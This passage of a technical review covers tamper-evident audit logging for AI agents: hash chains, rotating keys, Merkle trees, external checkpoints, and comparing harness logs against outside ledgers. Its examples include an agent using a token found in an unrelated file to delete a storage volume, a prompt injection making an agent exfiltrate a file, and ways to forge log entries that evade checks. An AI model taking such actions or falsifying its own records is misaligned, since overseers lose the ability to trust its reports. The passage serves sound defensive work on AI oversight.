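A gateway is a separate program that tool calls pass through to reach the tool. Recording this traffic directly captures what the agent sent rather than what its framework reported, an advantage that *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) emphasises. But a gateway may not receive every field a rule needs. Shaw sent the same test requests through four positions in one system: a wrapper in the agent's code, a hook that a coding agent calls before using a tool, a network proxy and a tool gateway. When the other three could carry a request, their decisions and audit records matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons. However, of 1,540 requests, the proxy could not carry 367, the hook 1,188 and the gateway 1,195. Most of the gaps at the hook and gateway came from the test setup, so the counts are a poor guide to what those positions could do with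 better configuration.

If a call reached the checking software without a destination, the software treated any rule about permitted destinations as "not applicable" and allowed the call. An operator could write such a rule, install a gateway that never passes on destinations, and have no control over where the agent sends data. Shaw notes that the log at least records the rule as not applicable, so someone who read it could discover the problem.

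Operating-system recorders are best at following what happens after a tool call starts. A harness may log only that the agent ran a script, and not which files the script opened or which programs it started. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a script that wrote and renamed a file, which an unrelated program then read. An ordinary application trace covered only the agent's own software. The operating-system recorder linked the later read to the agent in all 30 runs on each configuration. However, it stores no prompts, so it cannot show what the agent was trying to do.

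*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two views. Its recorder reads decrypted messages between agent and model, logs system events, and links the two by timing, by which program started which, and by matching names and commands. In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. The recorder captured 521 events and merged them into 37 that ran from the web page to the transmission. In the PocketOS case, a recorder like this could have connected the search for a token with the model output that preceded it. Railway's records would still have been needed to show what the deletion did on its servers.

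Designers also have to decide what the agent does when the recorder fails. *NovaFabric* lets the agent continue by default, which leaves a gap in the log. The alternative is to stop the agent until recording resumes, which is sensible for an agent making payments but could be dangerous for a robot helping someone down the stairs.

### Delay and storage

Recording adds little delay. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured a gateway that checks each tool call before it runs and can hold it for a person's approval. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, the gateway added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a one-second response. The measurement excludes the time a person takes to approve a call, and a gateway in another city would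 add network delay.

Most of the delay comes from checking the call. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), the median delay on simulated runs was 12.4 milliseconds, of which evaluating the policy took 6.8 and hashing and writing the record took 1.2. The delay also depends on the type of storage. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), an audit write took 39 to 56 microseconds in memory but 6.34 milliseconds to a database in a working product. Shaw's system checks each call with two policy engines and writes to a database before answering. On one laptop, its median delay ranged from 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent to 91.8 at the tool gateway. All of these delays are short compared with a model's response time.

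The operating-system recorders slow the whole task slightly instead of pausing each call. Zheng and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2.9% across three programming tasks, and Cui and colleagues measured slowdowns of between 0.2% and 3.5%.

Storage depends almost entirely on whether the log includes images, sound or long documents. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses 512 bytes per event. A day has 86,400 seconds, so at one event a second:

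512 bytes × 86,400 ≈ 44 MB a day

A robot that stores one 100 kB image a second needs far more:

100 kB × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 GB a day

A 32 GB memory card would hold about two years of the agent's events but less than four days of the robot's images. With the example images in the draft robot standard, the card would fill in about six days. One 307,200-byte image every ten seconds comes to about 2.7 GB a day, and the format doubles that to about 5.3 GB by writing each byte as two characters. Because the draft keeps all robot data in one sequence, the images also push out the much smaller motor and sensor readings after six days. Storing the images separately would let a maker keep those readings for months in almost no extra space.

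The 512 bytes for an agent are a low estimate, because the test events were short and a real agent may read whole documents. Harnesses also tend to resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If the conversation averages 400 kB, logging it in full for 1,000 steps takes 400 MB, most of it repetition. A recorder can avoid the repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash.

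## How later changes to a log are made detectable

After the recorder writes an entry, the entry is ordinary data on a disk, and anyone with enough access to the machine can change it. That could be an intruder, an employee, the operator's management, or an agent whose tools can write to the log's folder. *Agent Flight Recorder* considers an adversary who takes over the machine at some time t and can then do four things to the log:

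- edit an earlier entry;
- delete entries;
- change their order;
- fork the log, which means keeping two versions with the same beginning and showing them to different people.

An operator in dispute with two parties could benefit from a fork. It might give a regulator a log in which every safety check passed, and give its software supplier a log in which one check failed, to support a claim for compensation.

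Schneier and Kelsey explain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no defence can make new log entries trustworthy once an attacker controls the machine, because the attacker can make it write anything. Cryptography also cannot stop an attacker from deleting entries, although it can reveal the deletion. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

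A device with a constant, fast and secure connection to a trusted machine can send each log entry there. Many software agents have such a connection, but a robot or vehicle may be offline for hours. If the trusted machine belongs to the operator, the copy protects the operator against intruders but does not protect a customer who suspects the operator of changing the log.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the recorder puts the hash of each entry inside the next one:

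entry n = (content of n, H(entry n−1))

Here is an invented four-entry log of the PocketOS deletion.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Agent meets a credential mismatch in staging | None (a row of zeros) |
| e₂ | Agent opens an unrelated file and finds a token | H(e₁) |
| e₃ | Agent sends a request to delete the volume | H(e₂) |
| e₄ | Host confirms the deletion | H(e₃) |

Suppose someone wants to hide where the token came from and replaces e₂ with e₂′, which reads "user supplies a token". An auditor recomputes the hash of each entry and compares it with the hash stored in the next one. H(e₁) still matches the value in e₂′, but H(e₂′) differs from the H(e₂) stored in e₃, so the auditor knows that someone has changed either e₂ or the hash in e₃. Deleting e₂ or swapping it with e₃ also causes a mismatch.

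*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a service that authorises agents' tool calls, also numbers the entries. Its checker reports the first break it finds and whether the cause is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry or changed content.

The auditor has to hash the same bytes as the recorder did. In JSON, a text format that many logs use, software can write the same entry in several ways, for example with the fields in a different order, and each version has a different hash. A log could therefore fail the check even though nobody changed its contents. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids this by using an encoding that fixes the order of the fields and how numbers are written.

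The last entry, e₄, has no such protection because no later entry contains its hash. Someone can change e₄, or delete both e₃ and e₄, and the remaining entries still match. This is a serious weakness for accident investigation, because the harmful action is often close to the end of the log.

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested a chain by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With the chain alone, the checker detected 90% of edits, 90% of deletions and every change of order, missing only the edit and the deletion at the final event. The 90% therefore depends on the choice of positions, and testing every position would have given 99.99%.

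We can learn little from either percentage about a competent attacker, who would repair the chain. Anyone can compute the hash function, so someone who changes e₂ can write H(e₂′) into e₃, recompute the hash of e₃ and write that into e₄, which makes the chain valid again even though the history is false. The simulated attacker must have left the later hashes unchanged, because otherwise the checker would have found nothing.

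An attacker who changes an entry can also recompute the chain's hashes quickly. *AuditWeave* (2026) measured a hash-chained recorder at about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. At that speed, an attacker could rebuild a million-entry chain in under half a minute. To detect the change, the auditor needs either a secret that the attacker cannot recover or a hash that the attacker cannot change.

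### Keys that change after every entry

A message authentication code (MAC) works like a hash that also depends on a secret key. If the recorder stores a MAC with each entry, nobody without the key can produce a matching MAC for an altered entry. However, the recorder needs the key to compute the MACs, so an attacker who takes over the machine will find it there.

The solution is to replace the key after every entry and erase the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the goal in 1997 and called it forward integrity: a takeover today should not let anyone alter yesterday's entries undetected. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to achieve it. Without its encryption, the scheme works like this:

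1. The device and a trusted machine agree on a secret starting key, A₁.
2. For entry n with data Dₙ, the recorder extends a hash chain: Yₙ = H(Yₙ₋₁, Dₙ).
3. It computes a tag, Zₙ = MAC(Aₙ, Yₙ), and stores it with the entry.
4. It computes the next key, Aₙ₊₁ = H(Aₙ), and erases Aₙ.

Suppose an attacker takes over after the fourth entry and finds A₅. To change the second entry undetected, the attacker would have to recompute its tag and the two after it, which requires A₂, A₃ and A₄. Getting A₄ from A₅ means inverting the hash function, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. The trusted machine kept A₁, so it can derive every key and check every tag. Because each Y depends on all the entries up to that point, checking the final tag is enough to verify the whole log.

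The protection starts only when the recorder erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in between steps 3 and 4 gets the key for the newest entry and can alter that entry.

Deletion from the end of a log needs a further precaution, because if an attacker removes the third and fourth entries, the tags on the first two are still valid. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the recorder therefore finishes each log with a closing entry and then erases the last key. An attacker who holds A₅ cannot make a closing entry to follow the second entry, because that requires A₃. The trusted machine will detect that the shortened log has no valid closing entry. A power cut would also leave a log without a closing entry, so a missing one is a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering.

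The device also registers each new log with the trusted machine before using it. Otherwise an attacker could delete the entire log and claim that it never existed.

For an AI agent, this scheme is most useful because it protects the entries made before a takeover. If an agent gained control of its own recorder at 14:00, it could invent every later entry, but it could not remove the steps by which it gained control without leaving detectable signs, provided the recorder had logged them.

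The scheme does not protect outsiders against whoever holds the starting key, because that person can compute every later key and forge the whole log. If the operator runs the trusted machine, a customer has to trust that the operator has not forged the log. A regulator or an insurer could hold the key instead, but then the operator would have to trust them not to forge entries.

### Fast recorders in the operating system

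An operating system can generate thousands of events a second, and many recorders queue new events and process them a moment later. An attacker who gains full control during that delay can change the queued events before the recorder tags them. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) present Nitro, a recorder they built that tags each event inside the operating system's kernel as it happens. They assume that after an attack's first steps are recorded, Nitro has time to compute the tags and replace the keys before the attacker gains full control.

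Earlier recorders with changing keys had trouble protecting the end of the log. KennyLoggings stores a readable tag with every entry, so an attacker can delete the most recent entries and restore an older tag as the current one. QuickLog2 avoids this by keeping a single combined tag for a whole batch, but an auditor who finds a mismatch can't tell which entry caused it. Nitro also keeps a combined tag, but saves an encrypted copy of it from time to time. The auditor can find the last copy that still matches and trust the entries before it.

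An attacker with full control of the machine could still alter every log entry on it, leaving none to rely on. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues accept this and argue that recovering unaltered entries makes most sense when the machine also copies its log to storage that nobody can rewrite.

The recorders differed most in how much data they lost under load. The team ran seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server and a Linux kernel build.

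| Recorder | Tamper-evident | Log data lost across the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | No | 0 to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's tags added | Yes | 9.8 to 52.1% |
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 30.9 to 98.0% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0 to 2.2% |

An operator that switched from eAudit to QuickLog2 to protect its log against tampering could therefore lose most of the log whenever the machine was busy. Adding Nitro's tags to eAudit also made eAudit lose far more data. Nitro avoids this loss partly by making entries smaller. In the mail server test, its entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux's standard audit program, so there was much less to tag and store. Each processor core also has its own key, so the cores do not have to wait for one another.

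Nitro's developers ran these tests, which represent the heaviest loads. A typical agent makes perhaps one tool call a second, which any of these recorders could handle. But coding agents often compile software, and QuickLog2 lost 31% of the log during the kernel build, while Nitro lost nothing.

### Merkle trees

Changing keys protect a log against someone who takes over later. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logkeeper may be dishonest even from the first entry. The logkeeper must therefore keep proving to outsiders that it has not changed anything. With a hash chain, such a proof is very long because the outsider needs every entry or hash between the one in question and the end of the log.

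A Merkle tree makes the proof short. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
                /           \
        h1234                   h5678
       /     \                 /     \
   h12         h34         h56         h78
  /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
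h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7    h8
|     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
e1    e2    e3    e4    e5    e6    e7    e8
```

Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants to check the third entry. The operator sends e3 and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then computes:

h3 = H(e3)

h34 = H(h3, h4)

h1234 = H(h12, h34)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

If the result matches the root the auditor already had, e3 was the third entry when someone computed that root. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't show the auditor the other seven entries.

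Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for eight entries needs three hashes because 8 = 2³. A proof for a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and with SHA-256 those 20 hashes total 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof, whereas a hash chain might have required 800 MB.

An auditor also needs to know that today's log contains everything in last week's. Suppose the log had six entries when the auditor last looked, so that the old root was H(h1234, h56). It now has eight. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78, and the auditor computes both roots:

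old root = H(h1234, h56)

new root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))

If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in the two versions. If the operator had changed e2 in the meantime, h1234 would have changed too, and no single value of h1234 could produce both roots. This is called a consistency proof, and for n entries it needs at most about log₂ n + 1 hashes.

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies its second version. This version adds one marker byte before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes. Without the markers, someone could present a pair of hashes as a single entry, and the proof would still pass verification.

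*Right to History* (2026) applies the same design to the actions of AI agents, recorded at the operating-system level. The mathematics is the same because a tree can hold hashes of any data.

Many robots, unlike certificate logs, overwrite their oldest data. With a hash chain, an auditor can still check the surviving entries against one another, but cannot tell whether the earliest entries were deliberately deleted or overwritten as usual. Crosby and Wallach's tree can include labels at each node that describe the entries below it, such as their importance. The logkeeper can then delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it kept every entry the rule protects.

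These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach note that a logkeeper who knows that nobody will check a new entry can tamper with it freely. In their design, whoever submits an event receives a signed root and must immediately pass it on to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest. This would be hard to arrange for most software agents, because the harness both submits the events and keeps the log. The harness would have to send its roots to someone else.

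### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

A checkpoint is a hash of the log so far, such as a Merkle root or the last hash in a chain, held or published by someone the operator does not control. If the operator later rewrites an entry from before the checkpoint, the hash recomputed from the log will not match the checkpoint.

In Zhao's hypothetical example, the firm has a signed, hash-chained log but no outside checkpoint, so its staff could rewrite the March entries, rebuild the chain and sign it again. Zhao would check a claim that logs are tamper-proof against a checkpoint held by another party, though he says even this cannot show that the claim is true. He also reports that a draft internet standard for agents requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Without an outside checkpoint, an operator could meet that requirement with a chain that reveals careless tampering by intruders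 but not changes the operator makes itself.

*Agent Flight Recorder* compares several kinds of checkpoint by whom an outsider has to trust. The last column adds the main weakness of each.

| Kind of checkpoint | Whom an outsider has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | The holder can sign a second version |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | It can stamp two versions of the same log |
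| Transparency log | The log's operator | It can show different people different versions |
| Public blockchain | No single party, but the network has to keep running | Higher cost, and auditors must know which account to check |

A signed digest is a hash of the log with a digital signature. If the operator regularly sends digests to a customer or auditor, the recipient can detect later changes because the altered log won't match the digest they hold. If only the operator has the digests, it can replace them along with the log. Amazon's cloud service signs digests of its customers' activity logs, which works well for disputes that don't involve Amazon.

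A timestamping authority receives a hash of the log, adds the time and signs both, without seeing the log itself. Outsiders have to trust it not to backdate stamps and to keep its signing key safe. Because it signs any hash it receives, an operator could have both versions of a forked log stamped and show each to a different person. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, timestamps Merkle roots in this way. Its planned version would use an authority with "qualified" status under European Union law, which would give the timestamped roots a legal presumption of integrity that could matter more in a European court than the choice of cryptography.

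A transparency log, such as those used for website certificates, is a public, append-only list built on a Merkle tree. Anyone can request inclusion and consistency proofs, so the operator can't secretly remove a checkpoint that others have seen. However, Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest operator could fork the log by showing inconsistent versions to different people, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

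But such a fork is hard to maintain. Cox (2019), in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, explains that a victim's software remembers the last root it accepted and requires every later version of the log to extend it. The log's operator would therefore have to serve that victim a separate history forever. If the victim ever compared roots with another user, the two contradictory signed roots would prove the fork. Auditors can make detection more likely by routinely exchanging the roots they receive.

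A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain under common rules. For each batch of events, *Agent Flight Recorder* writes a 32-byte hash to such a ledger, with a link to the previous batch's hash. Two organisations in a dispute can both consult the ledger without having agreed in advance on a trusted party. But they need to know which account belongs to the recorder, because an operator could keep a second history under another account. In the paper's design, each recorder therefore publishes its account beforehand. If the account posts two hashes for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

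Most operators probably don't need a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* itself says that write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping authority or transparency log simpler and cheaper. A company that buys an agent service could name a timestamping authority in its contract with the supplier. A blockchain has a clearer advantage when something goes wrong between agents whose organisations have no contract with each other.

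Schneier and Kelsey also describe a variation in which two machines exchange the current values of their hash chains, and each records the other's value in its own log. If someone later changed entries that one machine had logged before the exchange, its hash chain would no longer match the value in the other machine's log. Delivery robots from rival companies could do this whenever they met, with no central service. If one company owned all the robots, it could rewrite all their logs together, so the exchange would add little protection for outsiders.

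All these checkpoints contain only hashes of the log. If the operator loses the entries or refuses to hand them over, the checkpoint proves that a log existed at a certain time, but nobody can use it to find out what the agent did. A checkpoint also can't reveal events that the recorder never wrote.

### Detection, delay and cost in the tests

*Agent Flight Recorder* tested the chain on its own, a version with a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and a full version that also wrote checkpoints to a blockchain.

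| Attack | Chain only | Chain and tree | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The checker raised no false alarms. The tree exposed changes to the last event because its root hash no longer matched the one stored when the recorder closed the batch. An attacker with full control of the machine could also have recomputed the tree, so this improvement holds only if the attacker leaves the tree alone or someone else has a copy of the original root hash.

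The result for forks is stronger. Both versions of a forked log are internally valid, so inspecting only one cannot reveal the fork. The checker found all ten forks by comparing their hashes with checkpoints from the original log. Any checkpoint of the original version that reached the auditor would also have exposed the fork. The tests therefore support the use of outside checkpoints, but they do not favor blockchains over other ways of providing them, since they did not include a timestamping authority or a transparency log.

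The median time to record an event was 47.6 microseconds in the full version and 20.3 microseconds for plain logging. The difference of about 27 microseconds is negligible compared with a model response that takes a second or more. One event in a hundred took much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and signing a blockchain transaction. A working product could do both steps in the background.

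The cost depends on how often the recorder writes a checkpoint. Longer gaps leave more entries exposed, because an attacker who takes over just before a checkpoint can rewrite everything since the previous one. The table gives the estimated cost for 100,000 events, at one event a second. Ethereum is a large public blockchain, and a layer-2 network is a cheaper network that bundles transactions and settles them on Ethereum.

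| Events per checkpoint | Longest exposed period | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

With a checkpoint every 100 events, an agent that ran all day would cost about $2 a day on the layer-2 network and almost $6,000 on Ethereum. The researchers measured how much computation a checkpoint needed in 100 transactions on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed fees. The 3,000-fold difference in cost is the ratio of those fees, which change constantly. Even if the layer-2 fee were ten times higher, the cost would be about $20 a day, which is small for most businesses.

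A program generated the test events across eight kinds of action, in proportions based on public documentation. Using synthetic events matters little for detecting a changed hash, which works the same way whatever the entry contains, but it matters more for measuring delay, because real entries may contain long documents that take longer to hash. The researchers also replayed a very small sample of real events, 38 from five runs of a coding agent, and the full version added about 14 microseconds per event. The exposed periods are based on a steady rate of one event per second. Real agents work in bursts, so an agent that goes quiet could leave its latest entries without a checkpoint for hours unless the recorder also wrote checkpoints at fixed times.

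The attacks were synthetic too. The researchers ran each detection test once, with a program that made a known change at a known place. They did not test stealing a signing key, rewriting a batch before its checkpoint or directing the auditor to the wrong account, though a real attacker would probably try those first.

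## How an auditor can tell whether anything is missing

Hash chains, changing keys and checkpoints protect an entry only after the recorder writes it, and they protect a false entry as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then modified aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a claim that every test had passed, which the model had never made. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

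A recorder can also lose entries by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets permission to refund $450 and pays it, just before the database holding the log crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes. After the restart the chain is shorter, but every remaining link is correct. An auditor checking who authorised the refund finds no entry and nothing in the log to show that one was lost.

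### Why a log cannot confirm its own completeness

Zhao bases a proof on this weakness. In his example, a hypothetical firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao says that before anyone can check this, the firm must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim then becomes that all the attachments the agent emailed to outside addresses in March complied with version 3 of the policy. This is narrower than the original statement, because it ignores emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a whole batch. Comparing the two versions is worthwhile because an operator could use this step to make a claim easier to satisfy.

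The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records include every action the claim covers, and each action complies.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one such action broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Suppose the auditor has only the agent's own log. The argument then runs as follows:

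1. In one possible history, the agent sent emails a and b, both with permission. Its log lists a and b, and the claim is true.
2. In another, it also sent email c without permission and left c out of the log. The log again lists a and b, but the claim is false.
3. A rule that reads only this log has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule, which never gives either verdict wrongly, can only return "undecidable".

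A sound rule that reads only the agent's log can never return "supported" for the claim that no violation occurred, because the log would be the same if the agent had committed a violation without logging it. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's entries don't change this, because leaving out a violation alters none of the entries they cover.

The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions but never invent them. That assumption is generous, since Dai and colleagues easily made aider invent a statement. The proof also assumes that other writers, such as the mail gateway, keep accurate records that the team cannot alter. The crucial premise is that the agent could have sent c without leaving a trace in any of these other records. If all email must pass through the gateway, step 2 fails, because the gateway's log would contain c.

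Zhao uses a strict standard of proof, setting aside financial auditors' use of samples and tolerance for small errors. An auditor who had read the harness's code and found that it writes an entry for every email could reasonably think the log was probably complete. That confidence would come from the code rather than the log, so it is consistent with the proof.

### Confirming and refuting a claim

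Refuting a claim like this takes much less evidence than confirming it. In Zhao's example, the gateway logged the email to the press address, and the authorisation server's log contains no permission for it. That one email contradicts the claim about March even if every other record is lost. Operators usually want to publish a confirmation, but for that the auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a permission and know that no email could bypass the gateway.

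Refuting the claim still requires one complete record. The violation here is the absence of permission, so the authorisation server's log must cover the whole period in which someone could have granted it.

In the case of the extra email, the agent's log shows three emails and the gateway's shows four. The server has no permission for the fourth, but the verdict on whether it is a violation is undecidable. The gateway recorded only the account that sent it, which people share with the agent, and the claim doesn't cover emails sent by a person. The auditor might have been able to settle the question if the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it. A second log can therefore reveal a discrepancy without containing enough to explain it. Zhao constructed these records for teaching and has not tested the method on real audits.

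### Can a careful reader spot the changes?

Hearsay, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues, tests how often readers with only one log notice something odd in it. Five coding harnesses, driven by Claude Sonnet 5, each did fourteen programming tasks twice. The researchers then copied 115 of the logs and changed each copy in one place by removing a message, inventing one or altering one, for example to make a failed test appear to have passed.

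They also revised their method five times to make the changes harder to spot, until a strong model shown both versions side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. A model from another vendor did slightly better, picking correctly 61% of the time, so the changes were subtle but not undetectable.

Each reader then saw one log at a time, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final change to the code. Three people read each log, and the table gives their majority verdict.

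| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, largely because it flagged logs readily whether or not they had been altered. Its detection rate was 43 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, about the same gap as Claude's 44. Even Claude's low false-alarm rate would be a problem in routine use. If 10 logs in 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them along with about 50 unaltered ones.

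Omissions were even harder to detect. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether each aider log was a faithful account. Claude labelled 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek labelled 8 of the 14 incomplete logs unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude identified the invented statement about the tests in all 14 logs that contained it, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement each time as the agent's own report.

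The logs still helped the three models identify the fault the agent had been working on. The models named it correctly in 74 to 91% of runs when they had a log, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers, putting the share of their quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words 18 to 55 percentage points too high.

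More capable models now exist and may be better at finding inconsistencies, but that doesn't help if an alteration leaves none.

### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues solve this with a program outside the harness that keeps its own ledger of the same run. It records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log. An event found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and a log entry with no match in the ledger was invented or altered.

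The comparison needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, and these exemptions can distort a test. On 115 altered logs from runs with a second vendor's model, the comparison caught 109 of the changes. But with only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs. After they added exemptions for what they had found in those logs, it flagged 1.

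The researchers therefore fixed all the rules and ran a fresh test with a third vendor's model, GPT-5.5, on three of the harnesses. This time the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The software also flagged every log that the researchers compared with the ledger of the wrong run, which shows that the rules were not too lax. This is strong evidence that the method works for coding tasks as short as those in the test, which lasted at most seven minutes.

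The comparison also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejected calls with an argument it did not recognise, and did not log those either. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the log was missing calls that the model had made, 37 out of 412 in total.

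SWE-agent refused almost all of these calls, so the actions missing from the log are mostly attempts that never ran. An investigator still loses evidence of what the model tried to do. If the model had proposed deleting a database along with two harmless calls, the log would not show the proposal. This fault was mostly confined to one harness, SWE-agent, which produced nearly all of the 33 misleading logs the researchers found among 365 unaltered ones.

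### Ways to defeat the ledger

The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log passed, because the software checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger. After a one-line fix, the software caught all 50 attempts in a second round, including 19 that reused genuine text. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

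A harness could give the model the same false result it writes in the log, so that the ledger contains it too. In 11 runs, the researchers used modified software to change a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The messages in the ledger were false, but the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs, whereas a ledger of messages alone would not have.

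The method fails if the harness can write to the ledger or contact the model by another route. In the GPT-5.5 test, the researchers prevented both by giving the harness its own restricted database account and a network with only one exit. The method also fails if the operator, who runs the ledger, rewrites it. To check for that, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls from two harnesses tested later, which sent their requests differently. The provider's copies also do not show which programs ran on the operator's machine.

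### A gateway that every action must pass

An operator can use a gateway as the second writer. The gateway must not lose entries itself, and Shaw tested a way to prevent such losses. In his system, the software that allows or blocks each tool call stores its decision in the log before it answers, and it doesn't answer if it can't store the decision.

Shaw crashed, froze and slowed parts of the system, cut its network connections and filled its storage. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the agent's side had an entry in the log. He then set the database to confirm each write before it was on disk. Seven decisions disappeared from the log over five runs, but every hash chain still verified. One ordinary database setting can therefore cause the log to lose entries in a crash. The tests ran on one laptop and did not include a power failure.

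This log lists decisions, and a decision to allow a call does not show that the call ran. In the main tests, 287 requests received no answer despite a recorded decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's side had stopped waiting. A log of deliveries, such as a mail gateway's, is better evidence that an action took place.

By default, Shaw's system also lets a call run when the decision software does not respond, and leaves a marker on the agent's side to show the gap. Operators can choose a stricter setting that blocks such calls, but the agent then depends on the gateway. For one customer, the gateway handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second and returned 99% of them within half a second. That is ample for a single agent but may not be enough for a company running thousands.

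None of this helps if the agent can bypass the gateway. An agent that can run commands on a computer can often contact a service directly, unless someone has blocked every other route. The operator may also control the gateway, in which case an outsider has the same reason to doubt the gateway's log as the agent's log.

### Records kept by the services

The service that the agent acts on could also be the second writer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public transparency log. The owner can later collect the receipts without relying on the agent or its operator, neither of which has the keys needed to forge one.

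An agent generates a receipt only when it calls a service, so the PocketOS agent's search for a token would have left none. Owners would also look up receipts by access token, so PocketOS would have had to think of checking the token its agent had found.

A valid receipt shows that one call happened, but a collection of valid receipts may still be incomplete. If there is no receipt, the agent may not have called the service, or the service may have failed to issue one. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. But many already keep logs for billing or security, and a customer's contract could require access to those logs.

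When agents from different organisations interact, the receiving organisation has a clearer motive to keep a log, because it may need to defend its own conduct. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the receiving organisation checks each request and records the actions it allows in its own signed log. The log contains hashes of the requests' details, so it reveals little about their content.

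### Attested hardware

A recorder can also run on hardware that the operator cannot secretly tamper with. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the main technology, a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it. Through remote attestation, the hardware can produce a cryptographic proof of exactly which code it is running, and an auditor elsewhere can check this proof against the code the operator says it uses. A separate security chip can add a record of the software the machine loaded when it started.

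*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary agent log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and attested hardware to a recorder sealed by the manufacturer. It recommends using both, because the log records who authorised what and the hardware confirms the identity of the system that wrote the log.

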